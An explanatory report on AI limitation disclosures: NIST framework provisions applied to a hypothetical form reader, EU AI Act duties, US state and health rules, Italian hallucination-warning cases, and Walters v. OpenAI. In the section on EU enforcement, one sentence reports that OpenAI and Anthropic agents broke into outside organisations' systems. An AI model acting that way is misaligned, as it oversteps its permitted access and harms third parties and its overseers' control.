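> **MAP 2.2 (knowledge limits and oversight).** The software reads scanned application forms in English. In our test it read 78% of handwritten fields correctly (95% interval 74–82%) and 97% of printed fields. Users should not rely on its reading of handwriting without a check, an instruction that also appears on the clerk's screen. A clerk compares each handwritten field with the scan and can overwrite the software's reading. **MEASURE 2.5 (limits of generalisation).** All the test forms came from one customer and one model of office scanner. We have not tested phone photographs, faxes or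 other languages, and our figures may not hold for them. New customers should test at least 400 of their own handwritten fields before they start. **MEASURE 2.6 (safe failure).** The software holds each field that it recognises as handwriting until a clerk confirms it. In the test it held 392 of 400 handwritten fields, including 85 of the 88 it had misread. It mistook the other eight for print and saved them, three with errors. It also saved 120 misread printed fields, because it does not hold print. Before the test, we set a maximum of one unchecked error per 100 fields. The result was 2.8, so we will not release this version.

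The last entry changes the picture. The hold works almost perfectly on handwriting, the known weakness, and the software still fails the company's own standard:

unchecked errors = (3 + 120) / 4,400 = 2.8%

Nearly all the remaining errors are in printed fields. The software reads print well, but the forms contain ten times as much print as handwriting. If a company had written only the first entry, it would have warned its customers about handwriting and probably thought no further about print. It could now hold printed fields with low confidence scores, or accept a higher error rate and explain why.

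The calculation also assumes that clerks catch every error in the fields they check. The tissue-image experiments suggest that clerks would miss some of the 85 misreadings. The risk of missed errors belongs under MEASURE 1.1 as unmeasured until the company has observed clerks at work.

### What the framework leaves open

The company chose its own maximum of one error per 100 fields. NIST does not set an accuracy threshold for any kind of system. Under MAP 1.5, organisations decide how much risk they will tolerate and write it down, and the Playbook suggests identifying a maximum above which they will not deploy the system. But NIST also allows organisations to carry out the functions in almost any order once they have a governance structure, so a company could test first and then set its tolerance to match the result. Setting the maximum before testing, and dating the entry, is an easy way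 to guard against this.

The lack of a standard format mainly hurts buyers, who may be unable to compare suppliers that document limitations differently. For example, one supplier could follow MAP 2.2 by reporting an error rate for each type of field, and another by writing a paragraph about the importance of human judgement.

The most serious gap for users is that nobody has to show them the record. MAP 2.2 calls for enough information to help "relevant AI actors" make decisions. NIST uses the OECD's definition of AI actors, which covers people and organisations that "play an active role in the AI system lifecycle", including those that deploy or operate AI. A clerk who runs the form reader could reasonably count as an AI actor, but the person whose handwriting it misreads fits the definition less easily. The organisation using the framework also decides which actors are relevant, so it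 could keep the record in an engineering folder that no clerk can open.

MAP 2.2 asks for information that helps someone make a decision, which is a better test than whether a heading is present. The form company's short warning about handwriting arguably fails this test. A buyer who wanted to enforce MAP 2.2 through a contract could name the clerks as relevant actors and list the decisions they have to make.

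### The case for flexibility

NIST wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector, so no single accuracy threshold would suit all of them. An archive that wants searchable copies of old letters can tolerate an error rate that would cause a bank serious losses.

A compulsory format can still produce uninformative disclosures. If Hugging Face had required developers to fill in the risk sections that many left blank, it would have received more text, but those with nothing to say could have just written "makes mistakes".

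Documentation also takes time, and more of it is not always better. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft for NIST, discuss several trade-offs. Longer documents can overwhelm readers and are harder to keep up to date. Some details that help a customer judge a model also help an attacker. A small company that tries to document everything may exhaust its resources and damage the product. They add that even superficial documentation may build more trust than none, although that is a doubtful benefit if the documentation hides a serious weakness.

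These arguments are strong on thresholds and length, but weaker as a reason for not telling users about a limitation the organisation has already measured. A company that has the 78% figure has already done the harder work of measuring it, and adding one sentence to a clerk's screen takes little effort.

### The Generative AI Profile and ISO/IEC 42001

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or industry. NIST released its Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) on 26 July 2024. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the profile helps organisations identify the risks particular to generative AI and proposes actions they can match to their priorities. The twelve risks it covers include "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination, and problems in how people work with AI systems, such as relying on them too much.

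For MEASURE 2.5, the profile advises against inferring what a system can do from narrow or anecdotal tests. For example, a few correct answers to legal questions are not enough to justify advertising a chatbot as a legal assistant. The profile is more specific than the main framework about what can go wrong, but it is also voluntary and does not provide a standard warning for providers to show users.

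ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, addresses users more directly. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to run its AI work. Under one of its controls, the organisation should determine what information users of an AI system need and provide it. Examples in the accompanying guidance include the system's limitations, its accuracy and the need for human oversight.

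An organisation can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, which gives a buyer more than the supplier's word. But the certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI systems, and is weak evidence of how well any one of them works. The form company could hold a certificate and still sell software that misreads a fifth of handwritten fields. The organisation also decides what information users need, and it can exclude a control if it justifies doing so. A buyer should therefore ask to see the user information as well as the certificate.

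### NIST's draft standard for documentation

NIST AI 300-1, a draft by Amironesei and Dunietz that NIST published in July 2026, could eventually give documentation the common format that the framework lacks. It has one template for datasets and one for models. The model template has eight main fields but requires only enough information to identify the model. Intended use and evaluation are optional.

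The draft also includes a more detailed default profile, which an organisation can claim to follow. These are some of its fields for models:

| Field | Status |
|---|---|
| Short description of the model | Required |
| Licence | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms |
| Test metrics and results | Recommended |
| Limitations | Recommended if the provider knows of likely uses for which the model is technically ill suited |
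| Performance limitations found in tests | Recommended if they would not necessarily be obvious to users |
| Out-of-scope uses | Optional |
| Separate results for different conditions | Optional |
| Measures of how reliable the test results are, such as confidence intervals | Optional |

A provider can leave out recommended fields and still validly claim to follow the profile. The form company could publish a conforming document that includes a description of its model, a version number for the document and a licence, but doesn't mention handwriting. Amironesei and Dunietz observe that stating an out-of-scope use can stop someone from using a model that way by accident, which makes it odd that the field is optional.

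The profile is stricter about datasets than about models, although most users deal with the model and never see the dataset. If others have publicly documented harm from a dataset or similar ones, its provider must include a risk analysis. For a model with the same history, the profile only recommends one.

Even in this form, one rule would help readers of long system cards. If a document contains information that belongs in a particular field, the provider has to put it there or add a reference to it. A company that admitted a weakness in its test results could not then leave out the limitations field.

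Anyone may write a new profile that makes optional fields compulsory, but a profile cannot relax the base template's requirements. The GovAI Coalition, for instance, could write one for public buyers that requires error rates for each condition, because vendors often leave performance results out of the coalition's FactSheets.

The bigger weakness is the draft's scope. It covers a model's architecture and parameters but excludes filters, interfaces and other parts of the finished system. It would not cover the form reader's rule for holding handwriting or the extra safeguards that distinguish Claude Fable from Claude Mythos. NIST says this is because the practice of documenting whole systems is less mature. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, responded to an earlier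 outline by asking for clearer guidance on whole systems. Excluding these parts matters more to users than the choice of optional fields, because users experience the whole system.

The public could comment on the draft until 16 September 2026, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). NIST plans to revise the draft and submit it to the US committee that works on international AI standards. The committee may then propose it to ISO and IEC. NIST expects such drafts to change during this process, and any resulting standard would also be voluntary.

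### How far the revision has got

NIST is revising the main framework as well, but it had not published a draft of the new version by early December 2026. The Playbook will follow once the framework is finished. Version 1.0 remains the text to use for now. NIST has also started work on a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water, and released a concept note for it on 7 April 2026.

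The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The seven provisions on limitations could stay almost unchanged, because none of them mentions misinformation or diversity, though MAP 1.1 includes effects on "the planet". NIST may change more than the plan requires.

The framework's name may change too. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. The new term has the same legal definition as the old one, so it covers software that reads forms as well as frontier models. NIST's *Super intelligence* page, last edited on 30 September, still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name. A buyer who wants to put MAP 2.2 into a contract is safer citing version 1.0 and copying out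 the provision, because the wording of the "current" framework could soon change.

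## What the law requires developers to disclose

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to tell deployers how accurate a system is, what makes it less accurate and what harm it could cause. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, already have a looser duty to explain their models' limitations to the companies that build on them. In the United States, the rules depend on the state and the industry. One of the most specific rules, which covers prediction tools in hospitals, is about to end.

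### Which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines two groups of high-risk systems. The first is systems for uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second is some of the AI inside medical devices, machinery and other products regulated by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

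The hypothetical form reader would probably be exempt, even if a bank used it for loan applications. A system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk. The Act's preamble lists converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task. If so, the company could sell the bank software that misreads a fifth of handwritten fields without having to disclose anything under these rules.

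The exemption does not cover software that profiles people. If the company added a feature that ranked job applicants by the contents of their forms, it would be providing a high-risk system.

### What the instructions for use must contain

High-risk systems must come with instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The European Commission's *Article 13*, the official online text with the July 2026 amendments, lists what the instructions must contain at minimum. The table uses invented examples for a system that reads forms and ranks job applicants.

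| What the provider must state | Example |
|---|---|
| Its identity and contact details | Company name, address and support line |
| Intended purpose | Ranking applications for office jobs, for a recruiter to review |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, as tested and as expected in use | The software reads 78% of handwritten fields and 97% of printed fields correctly |
| Known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels | Handwriting, faxes and phone photographs |
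| Known or foreseeable circumstances, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may threaten health, safety or fundamental rights | A misread qualification can push a suitable applicant down the list |
| Features that help to explain the output, where applicable | The screen shows which fields raised or lowered a ranking |
| Performance for particular people or groups, when appropriate | Results for applicants who first learned to write in another alphabet |
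| Requirements for the input, or relevant facts about the data, when appropriate | All the test forms came from one office scanner |
| Help with interpreting the output, where applicable | A difference of two points between applicants means little |
| Changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance | An update to the handwriting model every quarter |
| Human oversight measures | A clerk compares each handwritten field with the scan |
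| Hardware, expected lifetime and maintenance | Retest the software after changing scanners |
| How to collect and interpret the logs, where relevant | Where the software records a clerk's corrections |

A provider that follows this list will produce all four parts of a usable limitation statement. "May be less accurate on handwriting" would not be enough, because it doesn't include a level of accuracy. The overall figure of 95% would probably not be enough either, because the company knows that accuracy is lower on handwriting.

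The word "foreseeable" means that a company must mention phone photographs if it could have predicted that customers would send some, even if it has never tested its system on them. But it can do so without giving an error rate, so a deployer may still have to test this itself.

The weakest requirement covers performance for particular groups, which providers have to report only "when appropriate". The provider is the first to decide what is appropriate, and it may have a reason to leave out a poor result for one group. A regulator could disagree with that decision, but only after reviewing it.

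Explanations of a system's output can have limitations of their own. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old whose bank turns down her loan application and advises her to raise her account balance to $14,000. She plans to save for two years and reapply, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough. With a complicated model, either assumption may be false, and she has no way to find out.

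Günther and colleagues propose a card that states how far an explanation holds. The provider would first have to calculate this range. One sample card, based on old German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that this works only if the applicant does not open a checking account, and that a new job or more dependants could change the decision. They argue that such cards could help providers meet some of the Act's transparency requirements. The cards would also reach the applicant, whereas the instructions under Article 13 go only to the deployer.

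### How instructions become duties

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, whereas no one is required to follow a model card. If the instructions require a clerk to compare every handwritten field with the scan, an employer that skips this step breaks the law.

Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to carry it out. They must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform both the provider or distributor and the regulator.

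This gives providers an incentive to ask too much of deployers. A company could write "verify all outputs before use", which would shift the work and much of the blame to the deployer. The Act limits this by making the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Laws rarely mention overreliance. The tissue-image experiments showed, however, that awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

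Job applicants learn much less than employers. The deployer has to tell them that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make a decision about them, but it doesn't have to tell them how often the system is wrong. Under Article 86, some people can also ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has also required providers of ordinary chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, according to the European Commission. This notice prevents one kind of deception but doesn't tell users about the system's limitations, and a similar banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested made no detectable difference.

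### Later dates and the size of the fines

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms. Until the date that applies to its system, a provider that omits the handwriting result does not breach Article 13.

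National market surveillance authorities will do most of the checking once a system is on the market. They can request documents, evaluate the system and impose fines, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), though other authorities may check systems used by banks or the police. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's or deployer's duties depends on the size of the company. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a copy of the amended text, gives these limits:

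large company: the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

small or medium-sized company: the lower of the two

A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million, while a small firm with a turnover of €8 million could pay up to €240,000. The July amendment also extended the lower limit to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps. Companies that give regulators incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request face a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

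### What model providers must tell the companies that build on them

Suppose the form company builds its ranking feature on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The form company remains responsible for the finished system and has to write the instructions, although it did not train the model. It can measure its product's accuracy on real forms but cannot look inside the model to find out why certain applicants tend to rank lower, or whether the training data contained many CVs like theirs.

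Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to prepare two sets of documents. The first, which regulators can request, describes how the provider trained and tested the model and includes the test results. The second is for companies that build on the model. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations. Providers may still protect trade secrets.

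The Act is much less specific about what to write. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the second set of documents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, licence, size, accepted formats and the source of its training data. Limitations are not a separate item. The closest item is the maximum size of inputs and outputs, from which a developer could at least learn when a document is too long.

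Article 53 requires providers to supply the listed items and to give developers a good understanding of the model's limitations, so a provider that only fills in the list may not have done enough. Providers will probably treat the list as the standard anyway, because it is easier to check. The list also omits test results, which a developer choosing a model for hiring software needs as much as a regulator does.

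Researchers wrote *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* with developers and compliance staff from a partner bank. The paper argues that gaps in what the model's provider discloses make it harder for the hiring company to show that it complies and for the employer to oversee the system, and that the effects eventually reach the applicant.

Providers do not have to prepare either set of documents for models that have an open-source licence and whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. The exemption does not cover models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A company that builds on an exempt model has to rely on the model card, and few cards on Hugging Face list any actual risks.

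### The Code of Practice and its documentation form

Model providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, to show that they comply. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Providers that do not sign must find another way to show the Commission that they comply.

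The Code's Model Documentation Form combines the two sets of documents and marks each entry for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Providers describe the model's intended uses and may list uses they restrict or prohibit. Like Annex XII, the form has no section for limitations.

The Code partly makes up for this by having signatories promise to answer companies that need more information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. This could be more useful than another heading on a form, because the form company can ask specifically about handwritten CVs. But the company has to know what to ask, and the provider can't send results if it has never tested the model on handwritten CVs.

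### How the EU has used its powers so far

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now request information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the office prefers to start with technical discussions with providers and can use its formal powers if those discussions are not sufficient.

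The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* limits fines to intentional or negligent breaches and lets the provider respond first. The procedure was still in draft in October, according to Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026). The draft would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years.

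The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the office expects providers to have their documentation ready. The office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, which they could use if a supplier refused to explain a model's limitations.

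The best-known requests concern security. OpenAI and Anthropic received them after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. None of these topics directly concerns what a supplier tells its customers about everyday errors. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers also disagree about how far the Act applies in these cases.

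### California and Colorado

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report that includes its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. The law does not require them to describe tasks that the model performs badly.

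Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. They can put all of this in a system card. The law may therefore reinforce the emphasis on severe risks in the OpenAI and Anthropic cards, although both companies wrote such cards before the law existed. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

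Colorado's SB 24-205 came much closer to Article 13. As passed in 2024, the law required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers documentation of the system's "known or reasonably foreseeable limitations". Developers also had to describe harmful or inappropriate uses, explain how they evaluated the system's performance, and state how deployers should and should not use it. High-risk systems were those that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans or housing.

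The legislature postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 and reconsidered the text in its 2026 session. Developers should therefore follow the current statute and treat the 2024 wording only as an example of how a state can write such a duty.

### Prediction tools in hospitals

US hospitals use software that predicts which patients will return soon after going home or develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Many of these tools come with the hospital's electronic records software. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies records software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

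Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each prediction tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main subjects, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, the data behind it, and how well it performs. Developers have also had to describe the tasks, situations and patient groups for which they advise against using the tool.

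For example, a developer might have built a readmission score from the records of adults in large city hospitals. Before using the score, a rural children's hospital could learn from the attributes that its patients and setting differ from those in the data. It could also learn whether anyone had tested the score at a hospital that did not supply the data.

The requirement covered only tools supplied as part of certified software (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026), so a hospital that bought a tool separately had no right to the same information. The information was also meant mainly for hospitals, and a patient with a high sepsis score would probably never see it.

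ONC's new rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, removes the source attributes and a requirement for developers to manage the tools' risks. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, says the rule takes effect on 28 December, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed the earlier date for the change to decision-support tools. The old requirement is therefore still in the rules in early December, but developers have little reason to prepare new disclosures.

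ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but its final rule removes 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The final rule still removes the source attributes. ONC expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*), but that total includes many changes unrelated to AI, so it gives little indication of what the attributes cost.

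According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the agency made the proposal because nobody had shown that the attributes were clinically useful and because the White House wanted less regulation of AI. The first reason has some force, since researchers have rarely tested whether people who read model cards make fewer mistakes, and a nurse responding to a sepsis alert has no time to read 31 attributes.

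But ONC proposed the removal about a year after the requirement began, which is little time to collect such evidence. Usefulness at the bedside is also too narrow a test, because the people most likely to use the attributes are the staff who decide whether to buy a tool, which wards should have it and what to check after an update. A fairer study would compare which tools hospitals chose, and which errors hospitals caught, with and without the information.

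Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, as buyers can with NIST's provisions, and they can take their questions from the old list. A large hospital system will probably get answers, but a small one may have to accept whatever the supplier chooses to publish.

### Labels on medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical AI as a device, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. Federal rules already require the labelling of prescription devices to include relevant hazards, contraindications, side effects and precautions. Labelling includes manuals and on-screen instructions as well as package text.

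In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on applying these rules to AI. It recommends that manufacturers explain what the AI does, what inputs it needs, how they tested it, how well it performed and what limitations they know of. For example, a manufacturer might state that it had few scans from children, so results for them may be less accurate. The draft suggests a model card as one way to present this information and includes a sample. FDA guidance, draft or final, does not bind manufacturers. However, the FDA reviews the proposed labelling of many devices before they go on sale and is likely to question a manufacturer that ignores the advice.

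The FDA and ONC belong to the same department but have taken opposite positions on model cards. The difference matters most for some decision-support software that federal law has excluded from the definition of a device since 2016. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must not analyse medical images, among other conditions, and must let a doctor independently review the basis for its recommendations. Its developer therefore has to disclose something about how it reaches them. But once HTI-5 takes effect, neither the FDA's device rules nor ONC's certification rules will require the developer to report an error rate.

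### The regimes compared

| Rule | Who must disclose | To whom | What | In which form | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | Providers | Deployers | Intended purpose, accuracy, what affects it, and risks | Instructions for use | Mainly national authorities |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Model providers, except for many open-source models | Companies that build on the model | Capabilities and limitations | Technical documentation, or the Code's form | The AI Office |
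| California SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Frontier developers | The public | Intended uses and restrictions, plus catastrophic risks for large developers | Transparency report or system card | The attorney general |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (as passed in 2024) | Developers of high-risk systems | Deployers | Known or foreseeable limitations and harmful uses | Documentation | The attorney general |
| Federal health IT rule (until HTI-5 takes effect) | Developers of certified records software | Hospitals and other users | Intended use, known risks and limits, and performance | 31 source attributes | Certification bodies and ONC |
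| FDA device labelling | Device manufacturers | Clinicians and other users | Hazards and precautions, with known limitations recommended for AI | Labelling | The FDA, often before sale |

Only California's law requires developers to disclose information to the public, and it requires the least information about reliability. The more detailed rules require developers to inform a business or hospital, which then decides how much to pass on. An employer that receives the 78% figure under Article 13 must train the clerk who checks the forms to do the job properly, but does not have to give applicants the figure.

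The checks also happen at different times. The FDA can ask a manufacturer to correct a label before anyone uses the device. For most uses in Annex III, the AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance before sale, and regulators may not read the instructions until something has gone wrong. A vague statement could stay in use for years, particularly if nobody notices the errors it conceals.

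## How regulators and courts treat limitation warnings

Regulators can require a company to warn users about an AI system's limitations, and a company can rely on its warnings in court when someone sues over a false answer. Italy's competition authority has used consumer law to get three chatbot companies to display warnings in Italian. OpenAI relied on its warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case it won in the US state of Georgia in May 2025.

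If a regulator requires a company to tell users to "always check the answers", the company can later cite that warning in its defense in court. The requirement may therefore be less of a burden than it looks.

### Three investigations in Italy

Italy's competition authority (AGCM) also enforces consumer law. Between April and June 2025, it opened investigations into DeepSeek of China, Mistral AI of France and ScaleUp, a Turkish company whose NOVA AI app gives users access to other companies' models. It closed all three without finding an infringement, in return for promises that it made binding, according to its press release *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026).

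*Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), from Italy's communications regulator AGCOM, reproduces the authority's allegation that the companies had not told users clearly enough that their chatbots could hallucinate. DeepSeek had a notice in the chat window, "AI-generated, for reference only", but it was in English even when the user wrote in Italian and got an answer in Italian. Its terms of use were more explicit, mentioning errors and omissions and advising against treating answers as professional advice. They were also in English, however, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the home page to find the link.

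AGCOM's *Delibera n. 307/25/CONS* (2025) records that Mistral had no warning in the chat window. Mistral's help centre recommended checking answers for accuracy, but desktop users had to go through four screens to reach that advice, which seemed to exist only in English and French. *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that the authority found no warning in NOVA AI. The authority also objected that ScaleUp described the product confusingly, sometimes listing only ChatGPT and Gemini as available models and sometimes adding Claude and DeepSeek.

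The authority opened the cases under Articles 20, 21 and 22 of Italy's Consumer Code, which cover unfair commercial practices in general, misleading actions and misleading omissions, respectively. In the authority's view, choosing one chatbot over its competitors is a commercial decision even if the service is free, and a user who does not know about hallucinations makes that choice wrongly believing that the answers are fully reliable. The omission can also affect what the user later decides about health, money or a legal problem.

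The point about later decisions is the stronger of the two. Every chatbot hallucinates, so a warning that it can happen gives consumers little reason to prefer a competitor. They would need error rates to compare chatbots, and the authority did not request those. But the warning could lead someone to check an answer about a medicine before acting on it.

BDK Advokati points out that the AI Act did not require DeepSeek or ScaleUp to tell users about hallucinations. The Italian authority relied on consumer law instead. Because Italy's consumer code applies an EU directive on unfair commercial practices, authorities in other member states could probably bring similar cases.

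In response to the allegations, DeepSeek argued that nobody has found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that its existing notices were sufficient. Mistral argued that Italian consumer law did not apply before 29 May 2025, when it began promoting its chatbot, Le Chat, in Italy. The authority opened its case five days later. Mistral also called hallucination common knowledge, according to AGCM (2026), the published decision on Mistral. The authority accepted the companies' promises, so it did not have to rule on these arguments. The cases therefore leave open whether "AI-generated, for reference only" was illegal.

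### What the companies promised

The table gives the main warnings in English translation. The NOVA AI details come from PPC Land (2026), a trade publication.

| Service | Warning | Where it appears | When the user sees it in Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." | Below the chat box and on the sign-up page | In the chat, when the user writes in Italian |
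| Mistral, website | "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Learn more." | In the chat window, before and after login | When the browser's language is Italian |
| Mistral, app | "Possible errors in the answers. Learn more." | In the chat window, before and after login | When the app's language is Italian |
| NOVA AI | "AI answers may not be accurate. Make sure the information is correct." | In the chat window and on the sign-up page | In the app, when the user's internet address is Italian |

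DeepSeek also promised that answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance would include a banner telling users to check the answer's accuracy. All three companies linked their permanent warnings to terms of service in Italian. Mistral agreed to translate its whole website within four months, and ScaleUp agreed to explain that NOVA AI is a single interface to other companies' models.

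AGCM (2025), the decision on DeepSeek, approves the new banner because of its text and language, its visual prominence and its link to the terms. The authority particularly liked the word "always" and the explicit mention of inaccuracies. DeepSeek had already displayed its old notice below the chat box and in answers on sensitive subjects, so the investigation, which lasted more than eight months, mostly changed the wording in those places and added a notice at sign-up. The new wording is still an improvement, because "for reference only" didn't tell users what the problem was or what to do about it.

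The Mistral decision is less careful. The authority wrote that the warning clearly invites users to check the answers, both on the website and in the app, but only the website's version does. The app's version, which Mistral shortened for lack of space, mentions possible errors and offers a link, but does not ask users to check anything. The authority therefore approved a weaker warning for people who use Le Chat on their phones.

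An Italian speaker who uses an English-language browser may see Mistral's warning in English, even while chatting in Italian. Under DeepSeek's rule, the warning appears in the language of the conversation, which suits that person better.

### DeepSeek's promise to make fewer errors

DeepSeek went further than the other two by promising to invest in reducing hallucinations. It named four kinds, which arise in searches, text rewriting, legal matters and the model's behaviour. It said it would filter low-quality material out of its training data, then train the model further on specialised questions and answers, and then give it access to current information from authoritative sources.

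The authority called this an experiment in the self-correction of AI models, though it considered the warnings enough on their own to meet its concerns. It set no target, and as PPC Land observes, DeepSeek has to report that it has carried out the measures but doesn't have to show that its error rate fell. DeepSeek also said it was already letting its models consult outside sources before answering, which sounds much like the third measure. The promise could lead to better answers, but an outsider would have trouble proving that DeepSeek had broken it.

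The promises about warnings are easier to enforce. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out and 120 days to report back. A company that breaks its promises faces a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million. For repeated breaches, the authority can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days. It can also reopen a case if the facts change or the company supplied misleading information.

Italy's communications regulator refused to give the opinion that the competition authority requested, arguing that chatbots work like search engines and so come under the EU's Digital Services Act, which it enforces in Italy. The competition authority disagreed, partly on the basis of a small test. When its staff typed "Hi, how are you?" into Google, they got results about a song by Dalida, whereas DeepSeek replied that it was well. The communications regulator has reserved the right to bring its own cases,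 so it may still act even if a banner has satisfied the competition authority.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edited a news site about guns, used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarized the parts of the complaint that Riehl pasted in. When he then gave it a link to the complaint, it replied that it could not access the internet, but after further attempts it produced a summary. According to that summary, the foundation's treasurer, identified as the radio host Mark Walters, was accused of embezzlement, but the real lawsuit contained no such accusation.

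When Riehl asked for news reports about the case, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, before the lawsuit began. Within about an hour and a half he found that the accusation was false, and he never published it (ABA Journal). Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds that the law firm Loeb & Loeb details in its case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

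| Ground | What the judge found | What the warnings contributed |
|---|---|---|
| No defamatory meaning | A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as "actual facts" | A large part, together with what Riehl already knew |
| No fault | Walters had not shown negligence, let alone the higher standard that applies to public figures | Some, as evidence that OpenAI had taken care |
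| No damages | Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm and had not asked for a correction | Nothing |

Each ground was enough on its own for OpenAI to win, so it would have won without any warnings. The warnings mattered mainly for the first ground, which is also the one other companies would most like to use.

Riehl was an unusually well-prepared reader. He had a copy of the real complaint and a press release about it. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he sat on the foundation's board and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". Besides OpenAI's general disclaimers, he received two messages that gave him specific reasons to distrust ChatGPT's summary of the linked document. One said that ChatGPT could not open the link. The other, about its knowledge cutoff, arrived only after the false accusation.

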